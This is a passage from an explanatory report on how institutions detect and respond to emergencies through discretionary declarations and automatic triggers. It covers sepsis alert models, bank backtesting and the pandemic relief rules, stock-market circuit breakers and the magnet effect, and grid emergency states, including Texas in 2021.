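Switching off the alerts was a discretionary declaration that applied only to the committee's own hospital. Neither paper reports what replaced them, so staff presumably relied on their own observation. The committee apparently set no rule for when to turn the alerts back on. Wong and colleagues call the switch-off a pause, while Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model, and neither paper gives a date for its return. Singh described the threshold of 6 in the present tense when the study of the 24 hospitals came out in November 2021, so the alerts were probably running again by then.

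That study also came 19 months after Michigan's decision. Singh says the rise in scores seems to have been common at hospitals around the country. This is evidence that the problem wasn't limited to Michigan's nurses, but the committee had to decide without it. A body that received daily alert counts from all four health systems could have seen the pattern in March or April.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that front-line clinicians report when a model's predictions conflict with their own judgement, and that a committee make reporting easy, reply to the reports and run automatic checks for distribution shift. When an unexpected event such as a new disease affects a model, the committee can temporarily deactivate the model or have it retrained, depending on the cause. Under this arrangement, each hospital still has to discover the same emergency for itself.

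### A bank rule that counts a model's failures

Long before 2020, bank supervisors had an automatic way to detect models that underestimate risk. Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies use models to estimate how much they could lose, usually measured as *value at risk*. If a bank's one-day value at risk is €10 million at 99% confidence, it should lose more than €10 million on only one trading day in 100. With their supervisor's approval, banks can use these models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. Supervisors need to catch models that underestimate risk because such models save the bank money.

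Banks check their models by *backtesting*, which the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out for banks internationally. A bank compares each day's trading result with the model's estimate for that day, and counts how many days in the last 250, about a year of trading, had a loss larger than the estimate. The Basel Committee calls these days *exceptions*, and EU law calls them *overshootings*. An accurate model should have two or three a year.

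A count of up to four exceptions falls in the green zone, and the supervisor need not react. Five to nine is yellow, meaning the model may or may not be accurate, and ten or more is red, meaning it almost certainly has a problem. Supervisors use three zones because no single threshold works well. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of reaching five exceptions. If supervisors rejected models only at seven or more, they would have a 37.5% chance of wrongly accepting one that covers only 97% of days.

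The bank's capital requirement is roughly its average value at risk times a multiplier, and the multiplier rises with the count. Under the EU's table, in Article 366 of Regulation 575/2013, the multiplier starts at 3. The table adds nothing for up to four exceptions, 0.65 for seven and 1 for ten or more. For a bank with an average value at risk of €10 million, ignoring a second component of the requirement that is based on past periods of stress, this gives:

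| Exceptions in 250 days | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many | Multiplier | Capital requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 3.00 | €30.0 million |
| 7 | 1.4% | 3.65 | €36.5 million |
| 10 | 0.025% | 4.00 | €40.0 million |

The additions are meant to correct the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days means the model covered 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the loss a bank exceeds on 1% of days is about 1.14 times the loss it exceeds on 2%. Raising the estimate by 14% has the same effect as raising a multiplier of 3 by about 0.4, the addition the Basel Committee recommends for five exceptions.

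This is self-detection by a fixed rule, since the count uses only one bank's results and raises the multiplier without anybody's judgement.

The rule assumes that each day's result is independent of the others, which is false in a market crash. Suppose a model is accurate until daily price swings suddenly triple, and it takes a month to catch up. In that month, losses would exceed its estimate on about 22% of days instead of 1%, again assuming a normal distribution, which means four or five exceptions in 20 trading days. With four more, a bank that already had three ordinary exceptions on its record would reach seven, and its multiplier would rise from 3 to 3.65.

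The detector would correctly and fairly quickly signal that something had changed. But its designers built it to catch bad models, and an exception counts the same whether the model is bad or the world has changed. A higher count also raises the bank's capital requirement just as the bank is losing money. The bank can reduce the requirement by selling assets, which pushes prices down further. Economists call such rules *procyclical* because they make downturns worse. Each exception stays in the count for 250 trading days, so one from March 2020 would have affected the multiplier until about March 2021, however calm markets had become.

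### Suspending the count

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, acted first, using an existing power. Supervisors set part of each bank's multiplier separately from the count of exceptions. In a press release of 16 April 2020, the ECB announced a temporary reduction in this part so that banks could keep trading and markets would stay liquid. The reduction was intended to counteract the rise in the part that depends on exceptions, according to *ECB banking supervision provides temporary relief for capital requirements for market risk*, a note by the Maltese law firm Ganado Advocates. The ECB planned to review the decision after six months in light of market volatility. This was a weaker limit than an expiry date, because the relief would continue unless somebody decided to withdraw it.

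The count itself was harder to change. The Basel framework let supervisors smooth out extraordinary events, but EU law did not give them the full discretion to do so. Legislators had to add it, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2020/873* (2020), which they adopted on 24 June. The new Article 500c let supervisors permit a bank to leave exceptions out of the calculation if three conditions were met:

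- The circumstances were exceptional, and the supervisor decided each bank's case individually.
- The exceptions did not result from deficiencies in the bank's model.
- They occurred between 1 January 2020 and 31 December 2021.

The ECB announced its first pandemic relief for banks on 12 March. It cut the multiplier 35 days later, and Article 500c took effect on 27 June, 107 days after the first announcement. The law applied retroactively, so banks could remove exceptions from before June, but it couldn't undo any selling that the higher multiplier had already caused. A discretionary power already in place would have been much faster than passing a law in the middle of a crisis. EU lawmakers indirectly acknowledged this in the regulation by asking the European Commission to assess whether supervisors should have the same flexibility in future episodes of extreme volatility.

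Article 500c also had a clear exit rule. It could cover only exceptions that occurred before 2022, and the last of these would have dropped out of the 250-day count by about the end of 2022. The article's first version stayed in the law until 31 December 2024, according to Better Regulation's *Article 500c Exclusion of overshootings from the calculation of the back-testing addend* (2020), but by then there were no exceptions left for it to exclude.

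### Loan-loss models

Banks faced a similar problem with ordinary loans. Under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, a bank must set money aside for expected losses before a borrower misses a payment. The amount covers losses expected over the next 12 months, or over the loan's whole life if the risk of default has increased significantly.

Switching between these two can multiply the amount a bank has to set aside. Suppose that a bank has lent €100,000 for ten years and would lose 40% of it in a default. Ignoring repayments and interest, the bank sets aside €400 if the chance of default is 1% each year. If the yearly chance doubles to 2% and the bank judges the increase significant, it has to set aside about €7,300, or 18 times as much. Across a whole portfolio, these provisions reduce the bank's capital and its ability to lend.

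In March 2020, models were likely to make this switch for the wrong reasons. Governments and banks were granting payment holidays to whole classes of borrowers, including many who could have kept paying. A borrower who needs a payment holiday is probably in trouble in normal times, but in 2020 the payment holiday no longer meant the same thing, like a fever in the sepsis model. Economic forecasts caused a second problem. The ECB had evidence that a worse forecast for economic output could multiply estimated default risk several times. It also warned that extending a short-term forecast over a loan's remaining years could affect provisions more than the short-term downturn itself.

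In a press release of 20 March, the ECB recommended that banks avoid procyclical assumptions in their provisioning models. A week later, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes IFRS 9, published *IFRS 9 and covid-19* (2020). It told companies that they "should not continue to apply their existing ECL methodology mechanically" (ECL means expected credit losses). The IASB did not change the standard. It argued that IFRS 9 had always required judgement, and that payment holidays for whole classes of loans shouldn't automatically count as a significant increase in risk. It said that if a model couldn't reflect the pandemic, the bank should consider adjusting the model's result by hand, which bankers call an *overlay*.

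The ECB followed with detailed instructions on 1 April, in time for banks' first-quarter accounts. The ECB's *IFRS 9 in the context of the coronavirus (COVID-19) pandemic* (2020) warned that methods from normal times "may prove impaired". It expected banks to do the following:

- Start from the ECB's own forecasts of 12 March, which used data only up to the end of February, and adjust them for both the lockdowns and government support.
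- Rely on long-term forecasts wherever they had no reliable evidence for specific years.
- Recognise lifetime losses on a portion of a group of loans when the group as a whole had become riskier, without first identifying which borrowers were in trouble.

The ECB also wrote that it would not object if a bank assumed that the economy would rebound within 2020.

These were discretionary declarations, but neither body ordered banks to switch off a model. The ECB wrote that each bank should make its own assumptions and decide on its own provisions. The fallback was for people to adjust the model's output using their own judgement, within limits the authorities described. The declarations were quick because they needed no new law, but they did not guarantee that different banks would make similar adjustments.

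In the same regulation that dealt with exceptions, EU legislators then let banks add new provisions for loans that were not yet credit-impaired back to their capital. Banks could add back the full amount in 2020 and 2021, 75% in 2022, 50% in 2023, 25% in 2024 and nothing from 2025. American regulators also let banks reduce the effect of the US loan-loss standard on capital for up to two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virus impact won't derail international bad debt rules*.

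The gradual reduction avoids the sudden change of every bank losing its relief on a single expiry date. It also lets people plan years ahead, but it keeps an emergency measure in force long after the emergency.

### Relief for the economy or an excuse for bad models

Overruling the models is easiest to justify for value at risk. The rule raised a bank's capital multiplier for failing to predict a pandemic, and the higher multiplier wasn't needed to show that March 2020 was unusual. The model's estimates would also rise as it took in the volatile days, so the bank's capital requirement was already increasing before the multiplier was applied. If the rule had been left alone, many banks would have reduced their positions at once, in the same weeks that stock exchanges were halting trading.

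A critic could reply that banks hold capital for weeks like these. A 99% estimate is supposed to hold over good and bad days together, so a model that works only in calm markets is arguably deficient. Article 500c allows the exclusion only if there are no deficiencies, but it doesn't define them. The exclusion can also hide a model that was bad all along. Suppose a model has nine exceptions, four from before the pandemic and five from the spring of 2020. If the supervisor excludes the five, the multiplier falls from 3.85 to 3, even though nine exceptions is close to the seven or eight that a model covering only 97% of days would produce in an average year.

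Supervisors can tell the two cases apart better than a bank's own monitor can, because they have results from many banks. Exceptions that most banks recorded on the same few days were probably caused by the market, while exceptions at one bank on days when its competitors had none were more likely caused by its model. The requirement to decide case by case allows supervisors to make this comparison but doesn't oblige them to. A blanket exclusion would have been quicker, but it would also have excused exceptions caused by bad models across Europe.

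The risk is greater with loan losses, because there was no simple count to check anyone's judgement against. Banks had an interest in low provisions, and an official invitation to depart from their models could help them keep provisions low. The European Banking Federation, the industry's lobby, wanted more, and its *EBF letter to EBA Chair Campa* (2020) recommended a temporary regulatory carve-out from the accounting rules. In its statement, the IASB kept the standard in place and insisted that banks reflect worse economic conditions in their scenarios.

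The ECB wrote to all the large banks at once, so its remark about a rebound within 2020 also gave them the same optimistic assumption to adopt. If that assumption was wrong, they would all have set aside too little at the same time. On 4 December 2020, the ECB sent banks' chief executives additional guidance in *Identification and measurement of credit risk in the context of the coronavirus* (2020). An authority that tells banks how to depart from their models has to keep updating that advice, because banks may otherwise treat its first judgement as permanent.

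Disclosure is a partial remedy, but the EU required it unevenly. A bank that added provisions back to its capital had to publish what its capital ratios would have been without the relief. Investors could therefore still see the model's warning while its automatic consequence was suspended. Article 500c contains no such requirement for excluded exceptions, so outsiders can't use it to learn which banks received permission or whether any of them were hiding a bad model.

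## Trading halts across a whole market

While European bank supervisors were working out how to stop counting exceptions, US stock exchanges halted all trading four times in ten days. Each time, the exchanges' systems stopped trading because prices had crossed a threshold that people had chosen in 2012, without anyone judging that day that conditions were abnormal. This makes the market-wide halt, or *circuit breaker*, the clearest working example of an automatic trigger.

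### How the US rule works

The rule measures how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

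Level 1 and Level 2 can each stop trading only once a day. If the market halts after a 7% fall, reopens, recovers and falls 7% again, trading continues unless the fall reaches 13%. The time-of-day rule protects the normal close at 4 p.m., when exchanges set the day's final prices.

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and advisers from large trading firms, describes the procedure. Each morning, a shared data system calculates the day's three trigger values. From 9:30 a.m. it receives the index once a second. When the index crosses a trigger value, the system sends a message to its subscribers, and the exchanges halt trading in every share. After 15 minutes they reopen each share with an auction, so some shares start trading again later than others.

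A market-wide halt stops trading programs even if they don't detect the crisis, because the exchange stops executing their orders. A similar halt for AI systems would need some equivalent of the exchange, a point that all the systems' actions pass through.

As the index nears a threshold, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens a conference call with other exchanges and regulators. CME, the main exchange for US stock-index futures, doesn't subscribe to the data feed, so its staff halt trading by hand when they hear about the breach on the call. In March 2020 this took them about a minute each time, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. But the staff only pass on the trigger, and the halt doesn't depend on whether they agree with it.

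Changing the thresholds takes much longer than applying them. The exchanges propose a rule change, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made the current thresholds permanent after a pilot. It came 257 days after the NYSE filed its proposal, although nobody had commented on the proposal and it left all three thresholds unchanged. US law also lets the SEC suspend all trading at its discretion for up to 90 days, unless the President disapproves.

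### Thirty years of moving the threshold

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady concluded that the market had halted even without a rule requiring it to, through "chaos and system failure". The task force argued that it was "far better to design and implement coherent, coordinated circuit breaker mechanisms in advance". The exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breaker rule in 1988 and have revised it several times since.

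| Year | Thresholds | Halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (then 12% and 19%) | One hour, two hours |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points | 30 minutes, one hour |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | Up to one hour, up to two hours or the rest of the day, rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day |

The first thresholds were fixed numbers of points, so they went out of date as share prices rose. By July 1996, a 250-point fall was only 4.5%. The exchanges raised the thresholds, but not by enough. On 27 October 1997, the Dow fell 350 points (4.54%) and trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. It resumed at 3:06 p.m., and 24 minutes later the fall reached 550 points, which ended trading for the day. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low, since the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945 without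 needing a halt. They also found little evidence that buyers were running out. The exchanges responded to this false alarm by doubling the lower threshold.

The next failure came in the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading did not halt across the market. The Dow fell about 9%, short of the first threshold of 10%, and rebounded within minutes. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold applied only until 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32 p.m. The exchanges then lowered the thresholds and extended the hours in which they applied.

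The move from points to percentages fixed one kind of drift, but 7% may not remain the right threshold. According to the MWCB Working Group, the S&P 500 fell that far within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021, about once every four years, which leaves regulators with few cases to learn from. The 2022 order therefore requires the exchanges to send the SEC a report within six months of any halt and to review the rule whenever the market falls more than 5%. On 4 April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 closed about 6% down, enough for a review but not a halt. The NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) also describes three thresholds measured from the previous close.

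### The four halts of March 2020

The thresholds set in 2012 had never triggered a trading halt before the pandemic. In March 2020, the S&P 500 crossed the 7% threshold on four days. Times in the table are Eastern, and all falls are measured from the previous close.

| Date | Trading stopped | Reopening began | Largest fall that day | Fall at close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 9:49:13 | 8.01% | 7.6% |
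| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 9:50:44 | 9.58% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 9:45:01 | 12.18% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 13:11:17 | 9.83% | 5.2% |

On 16 March, trading stopped one second after it started, before most of the index's shares had opened on their main exchange. Futures on the index had fallen overnight by 5%, the most that CME then allowed, so investors had known for hours that the market would open much lower. The same happened before the halts on 9 and 12 March. In October 2020, CME widened its overnight limit to 7%, and it now reopens futures five minutes before a halt ends so that share traders have a recent price to go by.

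All of the more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, but exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 options trades that went through after the halts began. All S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and everything else within 30.

It is less clear whether the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they apparently did, without causing harm, because prices were less volatile after trading resumed. The SEC agreed that the halts did no apparent harm, but it found the evidence on calming inconclusive. Three halts came so early in the day that there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Share prices also normally swing most just after the open and then settle, even without a halt, and some shares became more volatile after trading resumed.

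*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* gives a more mixed account of the same days. It found that price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices both grew immediately after trading reopened, but trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall. However, four halts in ten days of extreme news are a small sample, and no one can observe how the market would have behaved on those mornings without a halt.

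### China's four-day circuit breaker

After a turbulent 2015, China's securities regulator introduced a market-wide trading halt in January 2016. The halt was tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% fall in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day.

On 4 January, the first day of the rule, the market crossed both thresholds. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, report that after the 15-minute halt the index took only seven minutes to reach the 7% threshold. On 7 January the market crossed both again, and the trading day lasted 30 minutes including the halt, so people could trade for only about 15 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

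The regulator used its discretion to switch off a failing automatic rule within hours, whereas US exchanges need SEC approval to change theirs. That discretion also makes the rule less predictable, since traders can't be sure it will still be in force tomorrow.

The failure has at least two explanations. One is that the 5% threshold was too tight for China. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, argues that the thresholds should have been wider because Chinese share prices normally move more than American ones (quoted by Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). The other is that the halt caused some of the selling, because investors knew they might soon be unable to sell. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

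### The rush towards a known threshold

Economists call the second explanation the *magnet effect*. Its most developed version is a mathematical model by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024).

The basic model has two groups of investors, who disagree about how much a share will pay out at the end of the day. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. While the market is open, the optimists can manage this debt by selling a little each time the price falls and repaying part of the loan. With no halts, the share price is roughly an average of what the two groups think it is worth, weighted by their wealth.

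Now suppose a rule closes the market if the price falls to a set level. Once trading stops, the optimists can't sell, and bad news during the closure could wipe out anyone who holds shares with borrowed money. The optimists must therefore have no borrowed position when the market closes. The pessimists have to be willing to hold the shares that the optimists no longer can, so the price has to fall to what the pessimists think those shares are worth.

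Suppose the optimists value a share at €100 and the pessimists at €90. If the optimists own 90% of the wealth, the price with no halts is about €99. Just before a halt, the price is €90. The optimists expect this and sell earlier, which pushes the price towards the threshold and makes it more likely to get there than it would be without the rule. The effect is larger when the pessimists own less of the wealth. If each group owned half, the price would start at about €95 and have less far to fall.

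The model also implies that regulators can easily set the threshold too tight. If they count how often prices fell by 5% in years without a halt rule, they will underestimate how often a 5% rule would stop trading, because the rule changes how investors behave. Any automatic trigger has this problem when the system's users know about the trigger. The emergency detectors discussed earlier are less affected, since a patient's temperature doesn't respond to the hospital's alarm threshold.

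In the model, a halt makes investors worse off if they trade mainly to share risk, but it can leave them better off overall if they trade mainly on irrational beliefs. But the basic model assumes that the market stays closed until the end of the day. A 15-minute halt leaves much less time for bad news, so the rush before one should be weaker.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on US stock-index futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the next threshold, prices moved more, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume rose. The rise in volatility also accelerated near the threshold, as the model predicts. However, whatever makes a market fall can also make it volatile. According to the MWCB Working Group, the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more on only five days between the introduction of the current rules and early 2021, all between 9 and 18 March 2020. Much of the evidence from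 close to the threshold must therefore come from less than two weeks at the start of a pandemic. An early assessment by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy also found that prices seemed to accelerate towards the threshold in those weeks, but warned that it was hard to tell what would have happened without a threshold.

Other studies found the opposite. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found that traders became less aggressive as prices neared the threshold for an automatic trading interruption, and that falling prices even reversed slightly. This was true whether or not the exchange disclosed the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that traders rush towards a limit they know. The World Federation of Exchanges also reports, in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, that traders held back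 before the March 2020 halts. The federation is the exchanges' trade body, so it has an interest in that finding.

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect either, but its main argument is weak. It points out that after each halt the S&P 500 fell past 7% and then stopped falling at levels unrelated to either threshold, such as 8.01% or 9.83%. However, Level 1 can stop trading only once a day, so after the halt traders had no reason to rush as the index neared 7% again. The index came close to the next threshold, 13%, on only one of the four days, 16 March, when it fell 12.18% and turned back. On 11 March, it had also turned back just short of the first threshold, after falling 6.07%. These two cases are evidence against a strong magnet effect, but they are too few to rule out a weak one.

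The 18 March halt is the best test of the four because it was the only one that came after hours of ordinary trading. The market started to fall at about 10:45 a.m. and took more than two hours to reach a 7% loss. From 12:50 to 12:55 p.m., just before the halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to January's level for most groups of shares. If investors had been rushing to sell, fewer buyers should have been left.

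In the two cases that look most like a rush, New York in 1997 and China in 2016, the second threshold was less than three percentage points beyond the first, and crossing it ended trading for the day. After the first halt, investors knew that a small further fall would leave them unable to trade until the next day. The current US rule puts six points between the first two thresholds, and the second brings only another 15-minute halt. This difference fits the model, in which investors fear being unable to trade, and explains why March 2020 produced so little sign of a rush. But the market has never come near the rule's 20% threshold, which ends trading for the day, so nobody knows how traders would behave there.

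Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) raise the same concern in *Circuit breakers and market runs*. Their model treats a falling market like a bank run, in which people sell because they expect others to sell, and a badly calibrated halt can cause the run it was meant to stop. Another remedy is to change what the trigger measures. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds a magnet effect in its own model and shows that basing the halt on volatility instead of the price level reduces it. Chen suggests that regulators look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly, and says he saw no obvious ones as the market neared the threshold in March 2020. A trigger based on such signs would be less likely to stop a market that is falling for good reasons, but it would be harder to define in advance and so more likely to need someone's judgement on the day.

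### Halts on single shares

US exchanges also halt trading in individual shares. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* describes limit up-limit down, a system the SEC approved in 2012. It sets a band around each share's price over the previous five minutes, and exchanges can't execute trades outside the band. The band was 5% either way for large companies' shares and 10% for most others, and twice as wide around the open and close. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

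This system is closer to self-detection than the market-wide rule is, because each pause depends on one security's own recent prices. It can respond to a fault in a single share that would hardly move an index of 500 companies, while the rest of the market keeps trading.

The drawback became clear on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell steeply at the open. The system paused trading over 1,200 times that day, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a share themselves. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with its holdings by buying one and selling the other. With some of the holdings paused, they couldn't work out what a fund was worth or hedge it, and many funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Each pause followed its rule, but together the pauses made the market harder to understand.

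The market-wide rule did not apply that morning because the S&P 500 did not fall 7%. The index was also less reliable than usual because many shares had not yet started trading. Its publisher later changed the calculation to use prices from all exchanges, not just the main one. According to the SEC, the NYSE believes this probably made the index more accurate in March 2020. The index is a single point of failure for a market-wide trigger, as a shared model is for the systems that use it.

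One way to combine the two systems would be to halt the whole market when enough single shares have paused, much as a supervisor could count flags from a thousand banks. The exchanges considered this in their review of March 2020. They found that very few shares had paused before the market-wide halts, so the count would have given no useful warning. This makes sense because the bands compare a share with its price five minutes earlier, and most of the fall on three of the four days had happened overnight. The reverse happened in 2015, when many shares paused but there was no market-wide halt. Each trigger can therefore miss conditions that the other detects. The exchanges left open the option of revisiting the idea after future events.

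### Europe's "exceptional circumstances"

The European Union has no market-wide halt, and each trading venue sets its own halts. The EU does have a declared mode for algorithmic *market makers*. Market makers are firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell, so that other investors always have someone to trade with. Most now use algorithms, which can withdraw from a falling market in milliseconds. EU law therefore requires an algorithmic firm that regularly acts as a market maker to sign an agreement with the venue and quote prices for at least half of each day's continuous trading hours.

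That duty lapses in "exceptional circumstances", which an EU regulation lists exhaustively:

- extreme volatility that sets off the venue's own halts for most of the instruments covered;
- war, industrial action, civil unrest or cyber sabotage;
- disorderly trading, with evidence such as delays in the venue's systems or many erroneous orders;
- problems at the firm itself that prevent it from managing its risks, such as a failed data feed;
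- for bonds and other instruments that aren't shares, periods when a regulator has suspended the usual publication of prices.

The venue has to announce all of these except the fourth, which concerns only one firm. The first is close to an automatic trigger, since the venue can count how many of its instruments have halted. Somebody at the venue has to weigh the evidence to decide whether trading is disorderly, or whether a strike or a cyberattack is serious enough to qualify. The venue must also announce the return to normal trading and publish its procedures for that in advance. The declaration can't continue past the market's close unless its cause can outlast the day, such as a war.

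This rule is the most direct example in these markets of an outside body telling many automated systems at once that conditions are abnormal. The declaration lifts market makers' duty to quote and imposes no new duty, so they may go on quoting. When one stops, other investors have fewer buyers just when they most want to sell. The reasoning for lifting the duty is that a firm forced to quote in chaos could lose enough to fail, and that firms would be reluctant to become market makers on those terms. The regulation has a separate category for milder trouble, "stressed market conditions", which includes the period just after a halt. The duty to quote continues in these conditions, and venues offer firms incentives to meet it.

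The exemption also matters less than it seems, because the duty is light. On a venue open for eight and a half hours, a market maker can be absent for more than four hours a day without any declaration. It could therefore stay away throughout a crash as short as the one in May 2010 and still keep to its agreement.

In 2024, EU lawmakers revised the main directive on financial markets and required the EU's markets authority to draft common principles for how venues set trading halts. Member states had to write the revision into national law by 29 September 2025. Venues still choose their own thresholds, so one venue can halt a share that trades in several countries while others continue to trade it.

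## Emergency states on the power grid

Generators have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment, and a large enough mismatch can black out a whole country. Grid operators therefore rely on two layers of protection. People in control rooms declare emergencies, which change what operators and utilities do over the next minutes and hours. Automatic devices all over the network disconnect customers or power stations within seconds. Operators' orders kept the Texas grid from collapsing in 2021, but the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed too fast in 2025 for any order to help.

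### Three levels of alert in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the grids of the United States and much of Canada. Its standard on emergency operations, EOP-011, defines three levels of energy emergency alert. Only a reliability coordinator, a control centre that oversees the grid across a large region, can declare an alert. It does so on its own initiative or at the request of a balancing authority, the body that keeps supply and demand equal in one area. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, is both a reliability coordinator and a balancing authority.

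| Level | Evidence | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All available power stations are in use, and the operator is worried about keeping its required reserve | Stop sales to other areas that the contracts allow it to interrupt |
| 2 | The operator can no longer meet its expected energy needs, but still has its minimum reserve | Ask the public to use less, lower the voltage slightly, cut off customers who agreed to this in advance |
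| 3 | The operator can't keep its minimum reserve, and cutting off other customers is imminent or under way | Order utilities to cut off "firm" customers, who never agreed to interruptions |

The coordinator can skip levels if conditions worsen quickly. It ends the alert when the balancing authority can again cover both its demand and its reserves. The alert also goes to neighbouring operators, who may have power to spare.

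Under the standard, these declarations are discretionary, since a worry about reserves is a matter of judgement. Texas added numerical thresholds. In 2021, ERCOT's rules called for level 1 when reserves fell below 2,300 megawatts (MW) and ERCOT didn't expect them to recover within 30 minutes, and for level 2 below 1,750 MW. These rules come close to an automatic trigger, although somebody still has to make the 30-minute forecast.

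### Europe's five system states

The EU classifies the condition of the network itself. Under Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), each transmission system operator, the company that runs the high-voltage network in a country or region, has to determine which of five states its system is in:

- Normal: voltage, power flows and frequency are within their limits, and they would stay there if any one item on a list of plausible failures occurred.
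- Alert: voltage and power flows are still within their limits, but reserves have been well short for more than 30 minutes, frequency has strayed for too long, or one failure on the list would push the system over a limit.
- Emergency: the system is outside a limit, the operator has activated part of its defence plan, or the control room's tools have failed for more than 30 minutes.
- Blackout: the area has lost more than half of its demand, or has had no voltage at all for at least three minutes.
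- Restoration: the operator has begun to rebuild the system.

The alert state has no counterpart in the trading halts or the hospital's sepsis committee. It applies when customers notice nothing but the grid might not withstand the next failure, and the operator must then act to return it to normal. The American levels can also start before anyone loses power, but they cover only energy shortages, whereas the EU states also cover voltage and overloaded lines.

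Emergency rules can also allow operators to suspend electricity trading. *Network code on electricity emergency and restoration*, EUR-Lex's summary of the companion regulation, describes when they may do so, for example when the means to support trading are unavailable.

### Relays that need no message

An alternating-current grid runs at a fixed frequency, 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. Large generators turn in step with each other at a speed tied to that frequency. If customers draw more power than the generators receive from their turbines, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Running too slowly can damage turbines, so protective equipment at power stations disconnects them, but each disconnection makes the shortage worse.

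Under-frequency load shedding is meant to interrupt this spiral. Utilities fit relays, automatic switches that measure frequency, to selected circuits. When frequency falls past a relay's set point, the relay cuts off the homes and businesses on its circuit within a fraction of a second. Engineers coordinate the settings in advance, both with each other and with the generators' protection. In Texas in 2021, they were:

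| Frequency | Customers | Power stations |
|---|---|---|
| 59.4 Hz | | May disconnect after 9 minutes |
| 59.3 Hz | First 5% of demand cut off | |
| 58.9 Hz | Another 10% cut off | |
| 58.5 Hz | Another 10% cut off | |
| 58.4 Hz | | May disconnect after 30 seconds |
| 58.0 Hz | | May disconnect after 2 seconds |
| 57.5 Hz | | May disconnect at once |

Suppose demand is 60,000 MW and power stations supplying 4,000 MW suddenly fail. Frequency drops, and at 59.3 Hz the relays cut off 3,000 MW of demand. The remaining generators may be able to cover the last 1,000 MW from their reserves. If they can't, frequency falls to 58.9 Hz and the second stage cuts off about 6,000 MW more, which is far too much and would push frequency above normal. Cutting in stages limits this kind of overshoot.

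These relays are hard to classify as either self-detection or an automatic trigger. Each one acts alone on its own measurement, as a monitor attached to a single model would. But frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a relay on a suburban street can detect a shortage hundreds of kilometres away. The invented banks had no such shared signal. People also chose all the relays' thresholds together, so the response is divided among them.

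But under these settings, if frequency stayed between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz, the power stations' nine minutes would run out without any relay cutting off customers.

### Texas, 15 February 2021

ERCOT issued its first notice of the coming severe cold on 8 February. On the night of 14 to 15 February, cold and ice shut down power stations while people turned up their heating. Texas has only small links to the rest of the American grid, so ERCOT could import very little.

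| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:15 a.m. | ERCOT declares level 1 |
| 1:07 a.m. | ERCOT declares level 2 |
| 1:20 a.m. | ERCOT declares level 3 and orders utilities to cut off 1,000 MW |
| 1:51 a.m. | Frequency falls below 59.4 Hz, which starts the nine-minute limit |
| 1:55 a.m. | Frequency rises above 59.4 Hz again, after a low of 59.302 Hz |
| Soon after 2 a.m. | ERCOT's orders have reached 10,500 MW |

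The nine-minute limit was a greater danger that night than the first relays, which would have cut off about 3,000 MW and pushed frequency back up. Frequency came within 0.002 Hz of the relays' setting but never reached it, so they did nothing during the 4 minutes and 23 seconds that frequency was below 59.4 Hz. After another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, power stations could have started to disconnect, and Texas might have lost its whole grid. Operators prevented this by ordering larger and larger cuts.

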